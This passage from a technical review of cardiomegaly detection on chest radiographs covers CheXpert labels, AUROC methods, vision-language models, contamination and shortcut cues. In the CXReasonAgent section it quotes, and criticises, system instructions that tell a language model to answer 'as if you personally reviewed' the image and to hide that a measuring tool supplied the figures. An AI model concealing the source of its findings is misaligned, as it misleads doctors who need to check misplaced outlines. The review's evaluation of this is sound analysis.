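An uncertain label can mean something different for other findings. For atelectasis, mapping uncertain labels to one was significantly better than mapping them to zero (0.858 against 0.811), probably because radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually think it is there. Reports often contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain, and the panel often judged such cases to be atelectasis without consolidation. In their final model, Irvin and colleagues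 therefore treated uncertainty as a third class for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, mapped it to one for atelectasis and edema, and used self-training for consolidation.

### Comparing a radiologist with a curve

On the 500 test studies, the final test compared the model with the three radiologists whose answers did not count towards the reference standard. A radiologist's yes-or-no answers give one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate, which make a single point, called an operating point, on an ROC plot. The model returns a probability, so it has a curve of points, one for each threshold.

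If the radiologist's point lies below the model's ROC curve, the model can match that radiologist's false-alarm rate and find more of the enlarged hearts. If the point lies above the curve, no threshold lets the model match the radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity. For example, suppose a hypothetical radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85%. A model with an AUROC of 0.90, whose scores for normal and enlarged hearts follow bell curves of equal width, would have a sensitivity of 78% at the same specificity. Of the 151 enlarged hearts in the test set, the radiologist would find about 113 and the model about 118.

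A majority vote of three such radiologists is much harder to beat than one radiologist alone. If the three made their errors independently, their vote would have a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 94%.

| Invented example | Specificity | Radiologists' sensitivity | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 85% | 75% | 78% |
| Majority vote of three | 94% | 84% | 60% |

Real radiologists tend to find the same images difficult, so the gain from voting is smaller in practice.

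For cardiomegaly, the model's curve lay above the points for all three radiologists but not above the point for their majority vote. The same was true for edema and pleural effusion. The model did better than two of the three radiologists on consolidation and worse than all three on atelectasis.

The model's AUROC for cardiomegaly was at least 0.90 on the test set, compared with 0.854 on the validation set. Scores usually fall on new data, especially when developers used the old data to choose the model. This rise is small enough to be chance, but the test set also had a steadier reference, a vote of five radiologists instead of three. The shift between these two samples from the same hospital is larger than any difference between the five ways of handling uncertain labels.

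Irvin and colleagues also plotted the labels their software had extracted from the test patients' reports. Even with every uncertain label counted as correct, the point for cardiomegaly was on or below the model's curve. The classifier therefore identified cardiomegaly at least as well as the kind of labels it was trained on. This is possible because omissions in the labels don't necessarily change how a classifier ranks the images.

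### Limits of the comparison

Neither the radiologists nor the model had the patient's history or earlier radiographs. Irvin and colleagues acknowledge this and cite studies in which radiologists read chest radiographs less accurately without such information. This put only the radiologists at a disadvantage, since they would normally have this information and the model can't use a patient's history.

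The researchers also did not test whether the differences between the model and the radiologists were statistically significant. If the model and one radiologist disagreed on 30 of the 151 enlarged hearts at equal false-alarm rates, the model would have to be right on at least 21 of those 30 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. That would be a lead of 12 patients, or 8 percentage points of sensitivity, and the model's curve can pass above a radiologist's point by much less.

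The method also slightly favours the model, because a radiologist commits to an answer before anyone knows the reference standard, whereas a curve includes every threshold the model might have used. The model may beat one radiologist at a threshold of 0.2 and another at 0.4, but a hospital has to choose a single threshold in advance. With only three radiologists, one unusually good or bad reader also makes a large difference to the result.

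A more serious problem is that the reference standard consists of the opinions of similar radiologists looking at the same images. Fytas and colleagues warn that a classifier that appears to beat radiologists may just agree better with a labelling convention. For cardiomegaly, a difference in strictness alone would not produce this effect, because a radiologist who ranks hearts as well as the model but requires a wider outline before answering yes would still fall on the model's curve. But a radiologist who makes a larger allowance for AP views than the panel does would rank the patients differently and fall below the curve, even if echocardiograms would have confirmed that radiologist's readings.

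There are 56 ways to choose a panel of five from the eight radiologists who labelled the test set, and each panel gives a slightly different reference standard. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, formed panels in this way to measure this variation. They recommend publishing the amount of disagreement along with the labels and, where appropriate, replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones. For atelectasis, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that five radiologists all saw the finding on 32 test images, none saw it on 200, and they disagreed on the remaining 268.

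Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, measured how well a panel's verdict on cardiomegaly can be reproduced. Two separate panels, each with three American radiologists, read 1,100 radiographs from five Indian hospitals. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for unreliable labels, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.51 between single readers, 0.66 between the majority votes of the two panels, and 0.68 after the members of each panel had discussed their disagreements. All three values are well below the kappa of 0.89 for cardiomegaly in the CheXthought readings, although the images and the statistic are different.

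Duggan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement about cardiomegaly to readers using different thresholds for an enlarged heart. In one case, two of the three readers first called the heart normal, but the third measured the cardiothoracic ratio and convinced them that it was enlarged. CheXpert's radiologists voted without discussion, so the reference standard would have labeled that heart normal, and a model that called it enlarged would have been marked wrong.

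### Label hierarchy and smoothing

Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, added two techniques to the baseline. The first, conditional training, uses CheXpert's hierarchy of labels. The network first trains only on images whose parent labels are positive, learning to recognise the more specific findings among them, and then trains on the full set. The final probability of cardiomegaly is the probability of its parent, enlarged cardiomediastinum, multiplied by the probability of cardiomegaly given the parent. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, the result is 0.54. The score for cardiomegaly can therefore never be higher than the score for its parent.

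This makes anatomical sense but does not fit the training labels, which rarely mark the parent as positive when cardiomegaly is positive. By Garbin and colleagues' counts, the first stage would leave out 93% of the images labelled positive for cardiomegaly. Conditional training still raised the validation AUROC for cardiomegaly, so part of the gain may come from something other than the hierarchy, such as the extra round of training.

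The second technique, label smoothing, replaces each uncertain label with a random number. Pham and colleagues drew this number from the range 0.55 to 0.85 in one version and 0 to 0.3 in another. Because the loss is linear in the target, over many images the random numbers have the same effect as their averages, 0.70 and 0.15. The first version in effect treats an uncertain report as a 70% chance of an enlarged heart. Pham and colleagues found the ranges by trial and acknowledge having no clear justification for them.

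A single DenseNet-121 had these AUROCs for cardiomegaly on the validation set.

| Training | Uncertain as 0 | Uncertain as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.813 | 0.780 |
| Conditional training | 0.835 | 0.816 |
| Smoothing | 0.815 | 0.834 |
| Both | 0.833 | 0.855 |

Without conditional training, the AUROC was 0.813 for a target of 0, 0.815 for an average target of 0.15, 0.834 for 0.70 and 0.780 for 1. The best score came from a target between the extremes, as one would expect if an uncertain report is evidence of an enlarged heart, though weaker evidence than a positive report. But each score has a margin of error of about 0.05.

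The plain versions also repeat part of Irvin and colleagues' comparison, and mapping uncertain labels to zero again did better than mapping them to one. Jain and colleagues found the same on the test set. These three small differences suggest that counting every uncertain heart as enlarged is slightly harmful, but they are not independent evidence because two of them come from the same 200 patients.

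Pham and colleagues' final model averaged six different networks and achieved an AUROC of 0.910 for cardiomegaly. They credit conditional training and smoothing as the main source of improvement over earlier work, but in their own results the averaging appears to have helped at least as much. Across the five findings, the two techniques raised the mean AUROC from 0.860 to 0.894, and the ensemble raised it to 0.940. For cardiomegaly, the best single network scored 0.855, almost the same as Irvin and colleagues' three-class ensemble.

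On the test set, the ensemble had a mean AUROC of 0.930 and outperformed an average of 2.6 of the three radiologists across the five findings, or 13 of 15 comparisons. Pham and colleagues report an average of 1.8 for the baseline, but the results in the original paper give 2.2, so the two counts may use different versions of the baseline or different rules. This comparison has the same limits as the first because it uses the same radiologists and reference standard.

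### Recent work on uncertain labels

Agarwal and Sinha (2025), in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images*, set each uncertain label to 0 or 1 at random, with roughly equal probability. On average, this is the same as a target of 0.5, plus noise. They report scores 2 to 3% higher than the CheXpert baseline for cardiomegaly, consolidation and edema on the same 200 patients. However, they also trained for longer, gave rare findings more weight and used separate networks for frontal and lateral views. They compared the result only with the published baseline, not with other ways of handling uncertain labels in their own network, so the gain can't be attributed to the random labels.

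Their experiments with image size are more informative. Reducing the image width from 224 to 197 pixels made no significant difference, but reducing it to 139 did. At 139 pixels, the 6 mm that can decide whether a borderline heart counts as enlarged covers only about two pixels.

Other researchers try to recover the degree of doubt from the report. *Rep-GLS* (2025) keeps Pham and colleagues' idea of smoothing but adjusts the amount to the uncertainty expressed in each report. It argues that errors from hedged wording are not random, although most methods for noisy labels assume they are. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) adds that the same hedging phrase can express different amounts of doubt in different contexts, so fixed rules cannot grade it. For cardiomegaly, CheXpert's labeller marks both "minimal cardiac enlargement" and "heart size is stable" as uncertain.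 A good grading system could give the first phrase a fairly high target and leave out the second.

*Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) examines whether a classifier is uncertain about the same cases as people. It uses disagreement between two rule-based labellers as a proxy for human uncertainty. This proxy is weak because the labellers process only the report text and can disagree over a phrase even when the image is clear.

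*Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), a study of arm radiographs, reports a stronger test. The researchers trained one model with uncertain labels counted as positive and another with them counted as negative, much as Irvin and colleagues did. For the test images, they settled every uncertain case by checking the patient's follow-up scans. For cardiomegaly, the equivalent check would be an echocardiogram.

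*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) still uses the simplest rule, mapping every uncertain CheXpert label to negative in both training and evaluation to avoid additional label noise. For cardiomegaly, however, this rule adds noise because it labels a heart as normal when a radiologist described it as minimally enlarged.

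## Later classifiers and vision-language models

The best average score on CheXpert's leaderboard rose from 0.907 to 0.930, which two teams reached using different methods. Researchers have since moved on to models that learn from unlabelled images or from reports, and to general-purpose models that answer questions about a radiograph in words.

### Training for AUROC directly

Ordinary training compares the network's probability with the label, one image at a time. AUROC depends on how the network ranks pairs of images, so a network can reduce its training loss without improving its AUROC. In *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020) therefore trained networks on a loss built from pairs.

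They could not use AUROC itself as the loss. A tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same and gives no hint about which way to adjust the weights. Researchers use a smooth substitute instead. A common one is the square loss:

loss for a pair = (1 − s⁺ + s⁻)²,

where s⁺ is the score of the positive image and s⁻ the score of the negative one. The loss is zero when the positive image scores exactly 1 higher, and it grows as the gap closes or reverses.

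CheXpert's positive and negative training studies for cardiomegaly make 3.6 billion pairs, far too many to go through. Fortunately, the average over all pairs splits into parts that need no pairing:

average loss = variance of positive scores + variance of negative scores + (1 − a + b)²,

where a and b are the average positive and negative scores. Take two enlarged hearts that score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal ones that score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.47, which add up to 0.57. Averaging the loss over the six pairs gives the same number.

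The last term's flaw is that it penalises a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. If the two averages are 1.5 apart, the term is 0.25, and training pushes the groups back together. Yuan and colleagues' margin loss sets this term to zero once the gap reaches a chosen size. They also found it less sensitive to wrong labels, which is useful on CheXpert, where reports leave out many enlarged hearts. It can't remove that problem, because the variance terms still penalise an enlarged heart labelled negative for scoring higher than the average normal heart.

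The method took first place in the CheXpert competition on 31 August 2020, ahead of about 150 other submissions. But its 0.930 only equalled what Pham and colleagues had achieved with an ensemble and an ordinary loss, so the new loss was not essential for a top score. The method's scores are also not probabilities, because adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A hospital would have to calibrate them before applying a threshold such as 0.2.

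### Combining many classifiers

In *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021), Giacomello, Lanzi and colleagues report cardiomegaly results for each step of building an ensemble. They trained seven standard networks on CheXpert's frontal images, using Pham and colleagues' conditional training and label smoothing. They then extracted each network's embedding of each image, the 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. They used these embeddings to train random forests and boosted trees, which are both classifiers made of many decision trees. The final ensemble gave more weight to classifiers whose probabilities were far from 0.5.

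| Classifier | AUROC for cardiomegaly |
|---|---|
| Best single network (DenseNet-121) | 0.800 |
| Plain average of seven networks | 0.811 |
| Best random forest | 0.822 |
| Plain average of the random forests | 0.828 |
| Best boosted trees | 0.867 |
| Final ensemble | 0.860 |

Cardiomegaly was the hardest of the five findings for the single networks and gained the most from the extra steps. However, the test set was the 202 frontal images in CheXpert's validation set, which gives a score of this size a margin of error of about 0.07. The 0.867 is also the best of seven results on those same images, so some of its lead is probably luck.

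On the 500-study test, the margin on a cardiomegaly AUROC of 0.90 is about 0.034, but two models share part of that error. If r is the correlation between their errors, the margin on the difference between them is

0.034 × √(2 × (1 − r)),

or about 0.02 when r is 0.8. A smaller lead on cardiomegaly could easily be chance. The leaderboard's scores are averages over five findings and therefore somewhat steadier, so the rise from 0.907 to 0.930 is probably real.

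### Learning from unlabelled images and from reports

Developers have also tried to depend less on labels. Microsoft trained RAD-DINO on radiographs alone, teaching the network to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of the same image. To detect a finding, a researcher leaves the network unchanged and fits a logistic regression to its embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled images than training a whole network.

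CheXzero, published in 2022, was trained on pairs of radiographs and reports from MIMIC-CXR. One network turned the image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the text. Training made the two lists similar for matching images and reports and dissimilar for mismatched ones, without using any cardiomegaly labels. To get a score, the user compares the image with two phrases, such as "cardiomegaly" and "no cardiomegaly". If the similarities are 2.0 and 1.2, the probability of cardiomegaly is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.2), or 0.69.

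Ark+ (2025), from Arizona State University, is a foundation model, meaning a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. It was trained on labels from several public collections, including CheXpert. Training used each collection in turn, with a separate output layer for each, so the developers did not have to reconcile different definitions of the same finding.

### Turning an answer into a score

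Most vision-language models now answer in text. When asked whether a radiograph shows cardiomegaly, such a model answers yes or no, so it has a single operating point on the ROC plot, as a radiologist does. An AUROC computed from these answers is the area under the straight lines joining that point to (0,0) and (1,1), which equals balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

A proper AUROC needs a graded score. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible one, so a researcher with access to these probabilities can use

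score = ln p(Yes) − ln p(No).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the score is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. Two images that both get the answer "Yes" can still rank differently. Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal these probabilities. A tester can instead ask such a model to grade its confidence in words, but with only a few grades many patients tie, and each tied pair counts as half right.

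### Ranking-PE

*Ranking-PE* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) scored models in both ways on 194 MIMIC-CXR radiographs taken one to three days after admission. Software extracted the labels from the radiology reports. The study left out uncertain and blank labels, so 74% of the test cases were positive. The models also received the patient's age, sex, type of admission, view and laboratory results, so the scores don't measure image reading alone.

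The study aimed to improve the prompt, the written instructions a model receives with each case. In prompt evolution, a language model tries a prompt on some examples, gets feedback on its mistakes and writes a new version, and the search continues from the better versions. Earlier methods compared prompts by the number of correct answers, but a prompt that always produces "Yes" does well by that measure when 74% of cases are positive. Ranking-PE instead counts correctly ordered pairs. It can count them directly, without a smooth substitute such as the square loss, because it rewrites the prompt rather than adjusting it in tiny steps. Its feedback also includes the model's confidence in each case and the case's rank among the others.

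| Model | AUROC, cardiomegaly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.613 | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.680 | 59.5% |
| The same, prompt evolved for accuracy | 0.681 | 58.0% |
| The same, prompt evolved by Ranking-PE | 0.713 | 66.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.611 | 56.2% |
| MedGemma-4B, prompt evolved for accuracy | 0.534 | 49.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, prompt evolved by Ranking-PE | 0.630 | 57.6% |
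| GPT-4o-mini | 0.547 | 50.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.715 | 66.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.690 | 58.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.642 | 61.4% |

Counting pairs during the search helped the fine-tuned Qwen model most. When Xia and colleagues went back to counting correct answers but kept the rest of the method, its AUROC fell from 0.713 to 0.682. Removing only the richer feedback lowered it to 0.706.

These differences are small for a test with about 144 positive and 50 negative cases, where an AUROC of 0.71 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. Xia and colleagues repeated each search three times and found a spread of about 0.01 for this model, but that spread reflects chance in the search, not in the choice of patients. Without any tuning, GPT-5-mini did as well as the best Qwen version, even though the four closed models were scored on a three-level verbal scale. None of the models in the table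 is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do. They also can't be compared with the 0.90 on CheXpert, because the patients and the source of the labels differ.

### What the evolved prompt advises

Ranking-PE's prompt search began with one sentence, "Judge if the target finding exists," and produced a page of instructions, some of which a radiologist would reject. The cardiomegaly prompt includes the rule "The heart should not exceed half the thoracic cavity in AP views," but that limit is meant for PA views. For unclear or portable images, it includes an instruction to "not rule out cardiomegaly without strong clinical or lab evidence". Radiologists are taught nearly the opposite, to accept a normal-looking heart on an AP view as normal.

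The prompt evolved for accuracy contains a similar error. It correctly describes the heart as appearing larger in AP views, but continues, "so cardiomegaly is more likely if the silhouette is large", even though this magnification makes a large silhouette weaker evidence of cardiomegaly.

Bad advice in a prompt can still raise the score. If patients with portable radiographs were more often labelled positive in this sample, a prompt that raises suspicion on portable images would put more pairs in the right order. The prompt would then contain a shortcut, stated in English. Xia and colleagues did not test this explanation. Some of the bad advice may also make no difference, since a search that keeps whatever scores well won't necessarily remove harmless mistakes. A doctor can at least read the prompt and object to it, which is impossible with a network's weights.

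### CheXpercept

*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models that detect a finding can also locate it. The benchmark has 2,100 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and 10,400 questions about seven findings, including cardiomegaly. Six medical experts checked the images, outlines and answers.

The questions come in four stages. First, the model classifies the finding as present or absent. Second, it assesses whether an outline drawn on the image needs major revision. If so, in the third stage it selects the coloured points where the outline should expand or shrink, and chooses the corrected version from four candidates. Fourth, it describes the finding's location, extent and severity. Choi and colleagues left out the fourth stage for cardiomegaly because its questions are about regions of the lung.

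The table gives results for six of the 14 models tested, across all seven findings. For these results, any mistake at one stage was corrected before the next.

| Model | Detect | Judge outline | Correct outline | Describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3% | 54.7% | 8.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 90.0% | 57.1% | 10.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2% | 50.6% | 2.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 88.5% | 55.3% | 2.0% | 28.7% |
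| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 91.4% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B (medical) | 66.8% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Most models showed almost no ability to judge an outline, a task on which guessing would score 50%. MedGemma1.5-4B's 66.8% for detection is no better than always answering yes, because the finding is present in two-thirds of the images. The model classified nearly all of the images as positive.

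Choi and colleagues break the results down by finding only for Gemini-3.1-pro. Its detection accuracy was lowest for cardiomegaly, at 80.7%, compared with 84.0% to 96.3% for the other six findings. It correctly ruled out cardiomegaly in 94 of the 100 hearts without it, which implies that it recognised about 148 of the 200 enlarged ones, for a sensitivity of about 74% and a specificity of 94%. It judged 60.0% of the heart outlines correctly and fully corrected 4.0% of the faulty ones.

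Choi and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is hard because the model has to compare two widths instead of recognising a texture. This fits the high specificity if the model reports cardiomegaly only when the heart is obviously large. The near-zero score for correcting outlines is less informative, because a model must get three questions about coloured points and candidate outlines exactly right to pass, and doctors who read radiographs never do this task. The detection score may overstate the model's ability, since the experts kept only images with a precise outline or a clear absence of the finding, which probably removed many borderline hearts.

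### Giving the model a measuring tool

Software can measure the heart and chest widths if a model has difficulty comparing them. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, first released in February 2026) combines a language model with software that outlines the heart and lungs and computes the cardiothoracic ratio. The language model does not receive the radiograph. It interprets the user's question, calls the right tool, and puts the result into a sentence. The system shows the image with both widths drawn on it on request.

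The tool classifies a heart as enlarged at a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.50 or higher on a PA view and 0.55 or higher on an AP view. The higher AP limit is a rough correction for magnification. The tool would classify the heart in the worked example, which measured 0.474 on a PA view and 0.505 on a bedside AP view, as normal on both. But a heart at the PA limit of 0.50 would measure about 0.53 at the bedside, below the AP limit, so the tool would miss the enlargement.

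Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,946 simulated conversations about 504 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, covering cardiomegaly and 11 other tasks. With Gemini-3-Flash as the system's language model, 99.7% of replies matched the reference evidence, compared with 43.1% when Gemini-3-Flash interpreted the images directly. On one radiograph, the system measured a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.42. Gemini-3-Flash estimated 0.40 directly from the image, while MedGemma 27B estimated about 0.6 and diagnosed cardiomegaly.

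The comparison favors the system, however, because the reference evidence came from the same measuring tool that the system uses. The 99.7% measures how faithfully the language model reports the tool's output, which is what Lee and colleagues set out to test, but not how often the patient's heart was enlarged when the system said so. A version that used fixed sentence templates instead of a language model, given the right tool output for each question, matched the evidence in every reply on a sample of 100 conversations, but it sometimes answered only part of the question.

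The system could mislead users because its instructions tell the language model to behave "as if you personally reviewed the chest X-ray image" and not to mention that the information came from elsewhere. A doctor who knew that a segmentation program had supplied the number would know to check for a misplaced outline. The system can show its measurement, but only if the doctor asks.

### Whether the answer depends on the image

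A model can also answer without using the radiograph. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested for this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026) by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's radiograph. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same label and change if the label is the opposite.

| System | Kept answer, same label | Changed answer, opposite label |
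|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with logistic regression | 82.3% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% |

The figures cover only answers that were correct on the original image, and they pool many findings. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answer about as often when the new radiograph had the same label as when it had the opposite one. The other four systems used the image, but they kept roughly half of their answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about CheXpert images.

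Much of this was not visible in ordinary accuracy scores. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model given only the question, scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, more than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral-Small-4-119B. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% by nearly always answering yes. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the radiograph with a photograph of a cat, LLaVA-Med-7B still answered yes, while Gemma-4-26B often replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

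Wrong labels explain some, but not all, of the unchanged answers. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. All eight systems have openly available weights, so the result does not extend to the strongest commercial models.

A model that passes the swap test uses something in the image, but not necessarily the heart, because another patient's radiograph also has different tubes, lettering and often a different view. Lotfinia and colleagues combine the results of the two swaps into one score, which is 0 for a system that ignores the image and 100 for a perfect one. The four systems that used the image scored between 22.7 and 41.8 overall, and between 16.1 and 33.5 on the questions where both replacement radiographs had the same view as the original. Part of their apparent skill may therefore have come from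 recognising the view, though this smaller set of questions may also have been harder.

### Contamination

Test data may also have been in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. It is hard to rule out when a developer trains on huge amounts of public data without listing it. CheXpert's test labels are now public, so a high score from a newer model is weaker evidence of accuracy unless the developer can show that the test set was not in the training data.

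Memorising even a small share of the test labels could raise a model's AUROC by more than the entire rise on the leaderboard. For example, a model might have a true AUROC of 0.85 on cardiomegaly but have memorised the labels of 10% of the test studies and rank those perfectly. Neither study is memorised in 81% of the pairs of one positive and one negative study, so the measured AUROC would be 0.81 × 0.85 + 0.19, or 0.88, a gain of 0.03.

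MIMIC-CXR carries a different risk, because many medical models openly train on it. General-purpose models are less likely to have picked it up from the web, since researchers need approval to download it and its terms forbid sending the images to ordinary public AI services. CheXpercept takes its radiographs from the training part of an earlier MIMIC-CXR collection, so a medical model may have learned from the same images and their reports. Such a model could have an advantage in detecting the finding but not in correcting an outline, because Choi and colleagues created the faulty outlines for the benchmark. Hulu-Med-32B's results, 91.4% for detection and 0.0% for correction, fit that pattern, but they would also fit if correcting outlines were simply harder, as the general-purpose models' results suggest.

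Swapping a radiograph for one with a different label does not detect memorisation, because a model that had memorised every radiograph and its label would change its answer correctly and score perfectly. The most reliable check is to test the model on images that no developer could have had, such as recent radiographs from a hospital that has never released any.

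## Artefacts that accompany the cardiomegaly label

A classifier that has memorised none of the test labels can still be responding to something in the image other than the heart. Doctors give pacemakers to people with heart disease and order bedside radiographs for people who are very ill. Images labelled positive for cardiomegaly therefore differ from the rest in more than the width of the heart. How much a network could gain from each difference depends on how often that difference appears with and without the label.

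### How much a cue can contribute

Suppose a share q₁ of the images with the label contain some cue, and a share q₀ of the images without the label contain it too. A classifier that looks only for the cue orders a pair of images correctly when the positive image has the cue and the negative one does not. When both have it or neither does, the pair is a tie and counts as half right. Adding these up gives

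AUROC of the cue alone = 0.5 + (q₁ − q₀) / 2.

Suppose 20% of patients with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker, compared with 4% of other patients. Using the pacemaker alone to predict an enlarged heart would give an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than guessing. But if 12% of all patients have an enlarged heart, 41% of those with a pacemaker have one, compared with 10% of those without. A rare cue can have little effect on the overall AUROC and still determine the prediction for the few patients who have it.

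Support devices are a common cue in CheXpert, where their label is positive in 56.4% of training studies. Irvin and colleagues count each label separately, so their totals do not show how often the devices label coincides with cardiomegaly. The label also groups pacemakers with feeding tubes, which have little to do with the heart.

### Pacemakers and defibrillators

In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025) explain that patients with enlarged hearts are more likely to need a pacemaker, and that years of artificial pacing can weaken and enlarge a heart. But many people receive a pacemaker for a rhythm problem that does not show on a radiograph, and their hearts may be of normal size.

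Several groups have found a link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly in public collections, though most did not measure it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues used 28,878 CheXpert images with added pacemaker labels. Their table of artefacts lists pacemakers as occurring "mainly" with cardiomegaly but gives no percentage. In *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Mashhaditafreshi, Tariq and colleagues trained two networks on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 combined, then asked a radiologist to review cardiomegaly errors on MIMIC-CXR images. The radiologist judged the sample cases to be borderline and observed that both networks closely associated pacemakers with cardiomegaly. Because this is one radiologist's impression of a few errors, it is a reason to test for a shortcut but does not prove that one exists.

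Kumar and colleagues came across the same link while editing images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on MIMIC-CXR radiographs, with text prompts that named each patient's findings. The prompts mentioned "support devices" but never pacemakers. When the researchers changed a prompt to "no cardiomegaly", the generator shrank the heart and removed the pacemaker but left the other tubes and wires in place. It had evidently learned to associate pacemakers with large hearts without a pacemaker label. The evidence is a few example images, which cannot show how strong the association is.

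In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect pacemakers in patients with acute respiratory failure, 9% of whom had a pacemaker. The network reached an AUROC of 0.97.

### Tubes, electrodes and chest drains

Breathing tubes, feeding tubes and heart monitor electrodes are weaker evidence about the heart, because intensive care patients have them whether the problem is in the heart, the lungs or elsewhere. In CheXpert, they could even be negatively correlated with the cardiomegaly label, because intensive care reports often omit an enlarged heart that hasn't changed.

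The best-studied device is the chest drain, a tube that lets air out of the chest after a lung has collapsed (a pneumothorax). For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) had two data science students search CheXpert's frontal images until they had found 300 pneumothorax cases with a drain. They then trained classifiers on up to 24,000 other CheXpert images and tested them on pneumothorax cases and an equal number of images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The AUROC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. The gap was wider on ChestX-ray14, where the AUROC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

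Increasing the training data from 4,000 to 24,000 images only narrowed the gap between patients with and without drains from 10 points to 8. The CheXpert score for patients without drains rose from 0.70 to 0.77, but the score for patients with drains rose too. Detecting a collapsed lung matters most in patients without a drain, because they have not yet had treatment.

A pacemaker should be a weaker shortcut for cardiomegaly than a chest drain is for pneumothorax. Doctors insert a drain to treat the pneumothorax itself, but they implant a pacemaker to treat heart rhythm problems or heart failure, not an enlarged heart.

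### AP and PA views

Sicker patients get AP views, and an AP view makes any heart look larger. For both reasons, cardiomegaly labels should be more common on AP images, although radiologists who allow for the magnification will weaken the effect. A developer can check this before training by counting the AP views with and without the label in CheXpert's files.

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) presents a method for finding what a classifier's errors have in common. A little over one-third of the chest radiographs used to test it were AP views. For some findings, the method identified AP images of healthy patients as hard to classify and those of ill patients as easy, as would be expected if the classifier treated the AP view as a sign of illness.

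Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested an extreme case of this. They selected 433 radiographs from PadChest, a public collection from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, so that all the enlarged hearts in the training and validation images were on AP views and all the normal hearts on PA views. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 275 of the images. The test set included both the same pairings and the reverse ones.

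| Test images | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, AP view | 29 | 100.0% |
| Normal heart, PA view | 28 | 96.4% |
| Enlarged heart, PA view | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal heart, AP view | 28 | 39.3% |

Accuracy was 98.2% on the pairings seen in training and 39.6% on the reversed ones, which is worse than chance. The problem was not visible during training because the validation images had the same pairing as the training images, so validation accuracy was 97.9%.

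The network got 21 of the 53 reversed images right. A network that used only the view would have got nearly all of them wrong, so this one had probably also learned something about the heart, though the view usually outweighed it. Magnification may explain some of the errors, but it changes the cardiothoracic ratio by only a few hundredths, so it is unlikely to explain errors on 60% of the images.

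Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a motivating example and do not claim that such a perfect pairing occurs in PadChest. In an ordinary collection, some enlarged hearts appear on PA views and some normal hearts on AP views, so the network could reduce its training errors by using the heart's appearance. The experiment shows that a network can fail badly when those cases are missing, and that an ordinary validation set would not reveal the failure.

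### Text markers and scanners

AP images often carry the word "AP" or "portable", so a network could also recognise the view from this lettering, without learning anything about how the chest looks. The lung-cropping experiment by Hasse and colleagues is some evidence that classifiers trained on CheXpert do not rely heavily on the lettering.

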